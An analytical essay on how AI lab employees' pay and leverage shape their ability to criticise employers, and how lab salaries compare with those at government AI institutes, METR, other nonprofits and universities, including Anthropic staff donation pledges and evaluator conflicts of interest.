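Many researchers now criticise their employers without resigning. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of scientists at OpenAI and other labs who challenge executives and influence policy, some of whom are among the best-paid scientists in the world. Curi argues that competition for talent has given them "enormous leverage over their employers", and lists favourable vesting schedules among their perks. Employees whose shares vest sooner have less to lose if they are dismissed for speaking out.

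Curi gives several examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticised it. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill for independent audits. Researchers at Anthropic complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

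The researchers may be taking credit for changes that would have happened anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives had also adapted to a political backlash and safety incidents, and now try to shape rules they expect anyway. The cancelled donation is the strongest example of the researchers' influence because Curi describes a specific plan, an objection to it and a reversal, but Brockman could have had other reasons.

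Several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns while still working there, about two months before the listing, when a fall in the company's expected value would have cost them most. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed a petition called "pacing the frontier", far too many for all of them to be irreplaceable. Ordinary employees may have felt safe signing alongside so many colleagues, since no lab would dismiss hundreds of researchers at once.

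This is good evidence against the simplest worry about silence, that anyone with a lot of shares keeps quiet. It is weaker evidence about whether people would speak out on matters that only a few of them know about. Signing a petition about the speed of AI development reveals nothing confidential, but someone who publishes a worrying test result breaks a duty of secrecy and is easy to identify.

The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive material, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a limit on dissent. OpenAI's stated reason was how the employees handled information, not their opinions, and a company that protects dangerous models does need to enforce secrecy. But whichever reading is right, colleagues who were deciding whether to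 speak up probably took the news as a warning.

### Why policy staff have less room to object

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could easily leave. His argument applies well to highly paid researchers, because rival labs would hire them within days and their own lab would struggle to replace them.

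Suppose an employee's public criticism costs a lab $5 million in lost business and political trouble. (All figures here are invented.) If the critic is a researcher whose departure would cost the lab $20 million, it is cheaper to put up with the criticism. If he is a policy manager whom the lab can replace for $300,000, it is cheaper to let him go. Dismissal may not hurt the policy manager much, since a law firm or lobbying company might pay him about the same. But he has little leverage in threatening to leave, because the lab can easily replace him.

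A policy manager's job also makes open disagreement harder. A researcher who attacks a bill that her employer supports is giving her own opinion, but when a policy manager does it, officials no longer know whether he speaks for the company, and he can't do his work. Curi found that officials in Washington were already frustrated by labs that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. One source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. If the first source is right, some of the influence researchers have gained came from their colleagues in policy.

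Scarcity can't fully explain why AI researchers speak out. Experienced counterintelligence investigators are also hard to find, but no public protest by a lab's security staff seems to have made the news. People argue with their employer in public at the universities many AI researchers come from, but not at the agencies security staff come from. Curi notes that several labs began as research groups that prized openness and still let researchers criticise rivals and discuss the AI race on X. A lab could restrict this without changing anyone's pay.

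Of the four people here who spoke publicly when they left, three worked in governance or policy. Kokotajlo worked on governance, Robinson worked on transparency, and Miles Brundage had led OpenAI's policy research. Brundage left in October 2024, saying he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. The fourth, Coxon, was a researcher. Four cases can't establish a difference between policy staff and researchers, but they are consistent with the idea that policy staff can't say much while they stay.

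If researchers have a voice because they are hard to replace, higher pay wouldn't give policy staff the same voice. It would let them save more in case they lost the job, but they would also give up more pay if they lost it. Legal protection for a wider range of employees, or a way to raise concerns directly with the board, would probably help them more.

Anthropic's staff also have some formal votes. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so employees can't outvote the founders on those matters. But if Mowshowitz is right that the founders need employees' support to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the staff could withhold that support. If each employee's Class E stock carries the same number of votes, a policy analyst on $250,000 would have as much say as a researcher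 on $850,000.

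## Whether lab pay drains governments, nonprofits and universities

Researchers who fall out with a lab often want to continue safety work, and most of that work outside the labs happens in governments, nonprofits and universities. These institutions test models, check labs' claims about them and train new researchers. They also need many of the people labs want to hire. If labs outbid them for the best candidates, these institutions may end up knowing less than the companies they check.

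### Pay outside the labs

The UK government's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff far more than is normal for their civil-service grade. Most offers for the job in its *Control Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The team attacks the monitors that labs, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use to catch misbehaving models, so a lab could hire the same people for its own red team.

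The institute reaches these figures by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary base salary. At the lowest of its five levels, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is £25,150 to £35,150. At the highest, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles a base of £74,605. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base alone, about £21,600 a year at the top level.

Even so, a beginner at a lab can earn more per week than an experienced researcher at the institute. Anthropic pays its fellows in Britain £2,310 a week, or about £120,000 over a full year, while the middle level at the institute pays £105,000 to £115,000. But fellows get this money for only four months, and some people value the job security of a permanent civil-service post.

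The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 for an evaluator in San Francisco. The upper figure is the 2026 federal pay cap. For most federal employees, salary plus the supplement for expensive cities can't exceed the pay of a certain rank of political appointee, so NIST couldn't pay this evaluator a higher salary under the ordinary rules.

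The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, hires many of its technical specialists as contract staff on the European Commission's general pay scale. It also pays METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to help it assess the risk of people losing control of AI, so it can use the work of evaluators whom it would struggle to employ directly.

METR now pays about as much base salary as a lab, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". In August 2026, METR offered $286,000 to $503,000 for an evaluator, while OpenAI advertises $295,000 to $500,000 for an alignment researcher. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advert offers more, at $328,000 to $579,000, and the top of that range is $79,000 above the most that OpenAI offers a senior insider-risk investigator. Transluce, a nonprofit lab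 in San Francisco, offers a similar $250,000 to $500,000 in its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* advert, though neither nonprofit has shares to offer.

These salaries are recent. An older METR advert that describes Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as new offered $158,000 to $276,000. If the jobs are comparable, the midpoint of the range has since risen by 82%. American nonprofits' tax returns, which cover officers and the best-paid staff, show similar pay before the rise. At AI safety and effective altruism groups, the most common pay in 2023 was around $178,000. Organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs. Returns covering 2026 salaries aren't due until 2027.

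Research institutes and universities pay the least. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered a senior data scientist £54,612 to £65,890 in July 2026 and a research engineer £45,505 to £51,241 that September. In the United States, NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* advert lists $60,000 to $120,000 for a researcher who works with the agency through a university.

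| Employer | Job | Yearly pay, without shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Research engineer | £45,505–51,241 | Alan Turing Institute |
| Alan Turing Institute | Senior data scientist | £54,612–65,890 | Alan Turing Institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | Red-team researcher, lowest to highest level | £65,000–145,000 | AI Security Institute |
| University post at NIST | Assistant research scientist | $60,000–120,000 | NIST |
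| CAISI | Frontier model evaluator | $121,785–197,200 | NIST |
| Transluce | Researcher or engineer | $250,000–500,000 | Transluce |
| METR | Evaluator | $286,000–503,000 | METR |
| METR | Security engineer | $328,000–579,000 | METR |
| OpenAI, for comparison | Alignment researcher | $295,000–500,000 | OpenAI |

Employers other than labs could also drain the public sector. The AI Security Institute's lowest salary for a red-teamer is almost £14,000 more than the Turing Institute's best-paid research engineer would get. METR's lowest salary for an evaluator is about $89,000 above the US federal pay cap.

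### What a government evaluator gives up

CAISI's evaluator and OpenAI's alignment researcher both work in San Francisco, so differences in the cost of living don't affect the comparison. The last row of the table adds to the lab's midpoint a hypothetical grant of $1 million in shares, spread over four years. The row also favors the government by valuing federal pension contributions at 20% of salary and the lab's at zero.

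| Point of comparison | CAISI evaluator | OpenAI alignment researcher | Yearly difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the band | $121,800 | $295,000 | $173,200 |
| Midpoint | $159,500 | $397,500 | $238,000 |
| Top of the band | $197,200 | $500,000 | $302,800 |
| Midpoint, with pension and shares | $191,400 | $647,500 | $456,100 |

OpenAI's base salary is about two and a half times CAISI's at every point in the range. Including shares, the evaluator gives up about $456,000 a year before tax by staying in government, or about $1.8 million over four years. After tax, the annual loss is perhaps $250,000. In the earlier notation, she stays only if *V*(government) exceeds *V*(lab) by at least the full difference in pay.

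The comparison assumes that one person could get either job at the same point in its pay band. Some CAISI evaluators couldn't get an offer from OpenAI, or would start at the bottom of its band, so they give up less by staying. The value of the shares is the least certain part of the comparison. If they were worth half as much, the yearly difference would fall to about $331,000.

If people judge money by the percentage it adds to what they have, the experts a government can recruit most cheaply are those a lab has already made rich. For the hypothetical early Anthropic employee with $27.5 million in vested shares, $456,000 is less than 2% of her wealth, compared with 91% for a newcomer with $500,000 in savings.

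Owning lab shares can legally limit what such recruits work on. CAISI's staff must file confidential financial reports soon after they start, and a federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, with exceptions for small holdings. A former Anthropic researcher who can't sell most of her shares until spring 2027 couldn't normally evaluate Claude before then.

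### Moves in both directions

Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI is important and short of resources. He added that people who asked about his move were often considering a similar one. His case shows that a government can sometimes hire a senior lab researcher without matching his lab pay, but it doesn't show how many others declined.

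The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Both are serious losses for a young institute, but pay may have had little to do with either. Gal, a professor at Oxford, had a university post to go back to.

Other leaders of the institute have taken on bigger roles within government. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, became interim head of AI policy at the department that houses the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Ilott's interim replacement had worked in government since 2007. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who previously worked at OpenAI, kept that post when she became the prime minister's AI adviser. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, who became director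 in August 2026, is a long-standing government adviser who also founded a start-up. The rest of government seems to draw on the institute's leaders at least as much as the labs do.

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's alignment team, joined the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in 2024 to lead its safety work. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later went to Anthropic. She left government soon after a change of administration, which gave her a reason to go regardless of what Anthropic paid.

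Nonprofits have also lost and gained people. Joe Carlsmith left a grant-maker for Anthropic, and Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR. METR's technical staff now include Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, so a nonprofit that pays well can also recruit from other nonprofits.

No government or lab seems to publish a count of people who leave governments, nonprofits and universities for labs. Even a full count wouldn't show whether pay caused the moves, because labs offer much besides money. A researcher may leave a university for a lab because she needs thousands of chips for her experiments, in which case a higher university salary wouldn't bring her back.

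*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, 2024) examines AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups, and the effect was stronger when the professors had tenure or came from leading universities. Start-up founding is a poor proxy for safety research, but the result suggests that a university loses more than the professor's own work. By hiring one supervisor, a lab may also reduce the number of young researchers who enter the field several years later.

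### What unfilled jobs show

In a job notice for specialists who test models' hacking abilities, CAISI cites a "severe shortage of candidates". The phrase is one of the legal grounds on which an American agency may skip the usual ranking of applicants, so it is not simply an admission that government can't compete. NIST applies it to whole occupations. The notice is therefore good evidence that the agency finds such people hard to recruit, but weaker evidence about how many applied for this job.

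That notice has other obstacles besides pay, and some engineers would turn down its terms even at $400,000 a year. Candidates need a current top-secret clearance and a degree with particular courses, and they must pass a drug test. CAISI reads only the first two pages of a résumé. The new employee may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest.

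The British institute had no open technical jobs on its careers page in November 2026. This is slight evidence against a severe shortage, because an employer that kept losing candidates to labs would normally have vacancies. But the institute may just have finished a round of hiring or spent its budget.

METR's case is more informative, because it has raised its pay and still finds hiring hard. In an undated appeal for donations, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR's recruiting was partly "constrained by our fundraising", especially given how fast lab pay was rising. By 2026 she described talent as the main limit. METR now matches labs' base salaries, and it offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate in its job advert *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*.

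On the other hand, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for a series of good hires, some straight from leading doctoral programmes. The two accounts are consistent if many people apply but few are experienced enough for the hardest jobs. In that case, higher pay lets METR compete for experienced people but doesn't quickly produce more of them.

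### Attempts to narrow the gap

Britain's technical allowance is the clearest case of a government changing its pay for AI experts. It lets ministers pay a few specialists more without raising salaries for every civil servant at the same grade. The AI Security Institute also places the red-team job outside the civil service's normal pay framework for digital staff, because it says the job needs deep expertise in frontier AI safety. An evaluator on £145,000 would earn about half as much if she moved to an ordinary government post at the same base salary, which gives her a reason to leave government when she leaves the institute.

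American agencies have less room to raise pay. NIST has its own pay system, which rewards performance and gives managers more freedom to set starting salaries than most agencies have, but a salary cap limits how much this helps senior staff. Bonuses can take an employee above that cap, but total annual pay from the government is generally limited to about $253,000 in 2026. This limit is below the lowest base salary for OpenAI's alignment researchers.

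CAISI also looks for experts it doesn't have to put on the federal payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page lists guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. A guest's home institution normally keeps paying them, so the pay cap matters less. Universities are natural partners for this, whereas a guest lent by a lab would be testing models for the government while being paid by a company that makes them.

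American law forbids outsiders to pay federal employees for their government work, so donors can't top up an official's salary. But they can pay a nonprofit or university to lend someone to an agency under a formal exchange scheme. The British institute also takes people on secondment, and tells them their benefits may differ from those of its own staff.

Fellowships let people early in their careers gain experience without first getting a job at a lab. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, refers newcomers to two of them, the MATS programme and the Astra Fellowship. However, fellowships add junior researchers, and MATS found that safety organisations are mostly short of senior ones.

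### Training people who may work elsewhere

Labs also train people whom other employers can later hire. Anthropic's Residency, which helps senior people from other fields move into AI safety, lasts six months at most. A professor who then returns to a university can supervise doctoral students in AI safety, which she couldn't have done before. A founder might start a company that tests models. Few universities could afford to pay people Anthropic's rates while they change fields.

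If every resident later took a permanent job at Anthropic, the Residency would work more like a long job interview. To judge its effect on the wider field, one would need to know where residents and fellows work a year or two later, and what they would have done without the programme. Most of Anthropic's fellows do at least produce a research paper that everyone can use.

High pay could also enlarge the field indirectly, by drawing more students into it. A student choosing a doctoral subject in 2026 can see that safety research leads to salaries of $350,000 or more, which wasn't true five years earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 students a year used to choose the subject and labs hired 60 of the graduates, leaving 140 for governments, nonprofits and universities. If better prospects raise the intake to 400 and labs hire 240, the other employers get 160, which is 20 more than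 before, even though the labs' share has risen from 30% to 60%. If the intake rises only to 300 and labs still hire 240, the other employers get 60.

This takes years, while a lab can hire a senior evaluator within weeks. So lab pay could cause a shortage of experienced people outside labs now and still increase the number of researchers by the early 2030s.

### What Anthropic's staff have pledged

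Labs may also give something back through their employees' donations. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme and have pledged about $23 billion in shares. Anthropic matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that the matching would add roughly $53 billion, for a total of $76 billion.

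That estimate uses a share price of about $95. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, the total was about $70 billion. The figures imply an average match of 2.3 to one, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares come from people who qualify for the higher rate. At the offer price of $83, the staff's own pledges were worth about $20 billion, or 9% of the $232 billion that Fore calculated for all employees' stakes.

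Two larger sums are separate from this. Anthropic gave 5% of its shares to its own Public Benefit Fund, and its seven co-founders have said they will donate 80% of their equity. According to Canelakes, the company's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Little of the staff's money has reached charities since the listing. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until a lock-up ends in spring. Many will probably give first to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants later. Canelakes notes that these funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so the money could stay in them for years after the lock-up ends.

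Nobody has published a breakdown of how much will go to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says much of it will probably pass through advisers linked to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. These groups fund safety research, but their advice may also lead donors to fund malaria nets or animal welfare. By early 2026, staff had also donated $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including supporters of AI safety laws.

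If even 10% of the $70 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get $700 million a year. That would cover the base salaries of almost 1,800 evaluators at the midpoint of METR's pay band, while METR itself has about 35 staff.

### Whether money can replace the people who left

Someone who moves to a lab today is unlikely to donate enough to cover a replacement's salary. Suppose an evaluator leaves METR for Anthropic and receives $250,000 of shares a year. If she gives away a quarter of them, the most Anthropic will match, charities receive $125,000 a year, including the match. That is less than a third of a METR evaluator's midpoint salary, so the share price would have to more than triple before her matched gifts paid for a replacement.

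By contrast, if an early employee has $10 million in shares and gives half, the three-to-one match turns her $5 million into $20 million. That would pay ten METR evaluators for about five years. Donations from people who joined Anthropic when its shares were cheap could easily outweigh the loss of their labour, provided that suitable people want the jobs the money would fund.

That condition may be hard to meet. When experienced people are scarce, nonprofits with more money may bid against one another for the same few, so that donations raise salaries more than the number of evaluators. METR's higher pay could push up salaries at Redwood or a university in this way. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that connects donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

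Money is an even worse substitute in government. Donors can't legally raise CAISI's salaries, and a nonprofit can't take over an agency's powers or, usually, its access to secrets. Donations can fund research that officials use, but someone inside the agency still has to be able to judge that research.

### Evaluators and donors from the labs

A nonprofit that depends on gifts from lab staff may find it hard to criticise their employer. If it receives $5 million a year in donated Anthropic shares, a critical report that lowered the share price by 10% would cost it $500,000 a year. The bigger danger is that offended donors would give to other nonprofits instead.

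METR has tightened its donation rules as lab employees have become richer. When Barnes wrote her undated appeal, METR accepted gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such money made up less than half of its funding. In early 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. METR now says it can't accept any donation made "by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees, though it could probably make better use of their new wealth than any other evaluator.

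Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI capabilities, does accept money from large labs. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published rules on gifts from lab staff. The conflict of interest is most serious for groups that might review a lab's safety claims. Anthropic's scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to those groups.

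Donors' preferences could also shape the field even if nobody softens a report. Transformer expects groups that do research or evaluations useful to Anthropic to attract more of the money than groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI. The field could then grow a lot while the groups that disagree most with the labs stay poorly funded. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it has an interest in the subject itself.

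Refusing donations from lab employees doesn't remove all of METR's financial ties to the labs. METR uses large amounts of free computing from the labs it tests, through access to their models. Its supporters also include the Astralis Foundation and pooled funds run by Longview, both of which Transformer names as likely recipients of money from Anthropic's staff. An employee who gives to a pooled fund without naming a charity could unintentionally fund METR's evaluators, unless the fund keeps lab money separate.
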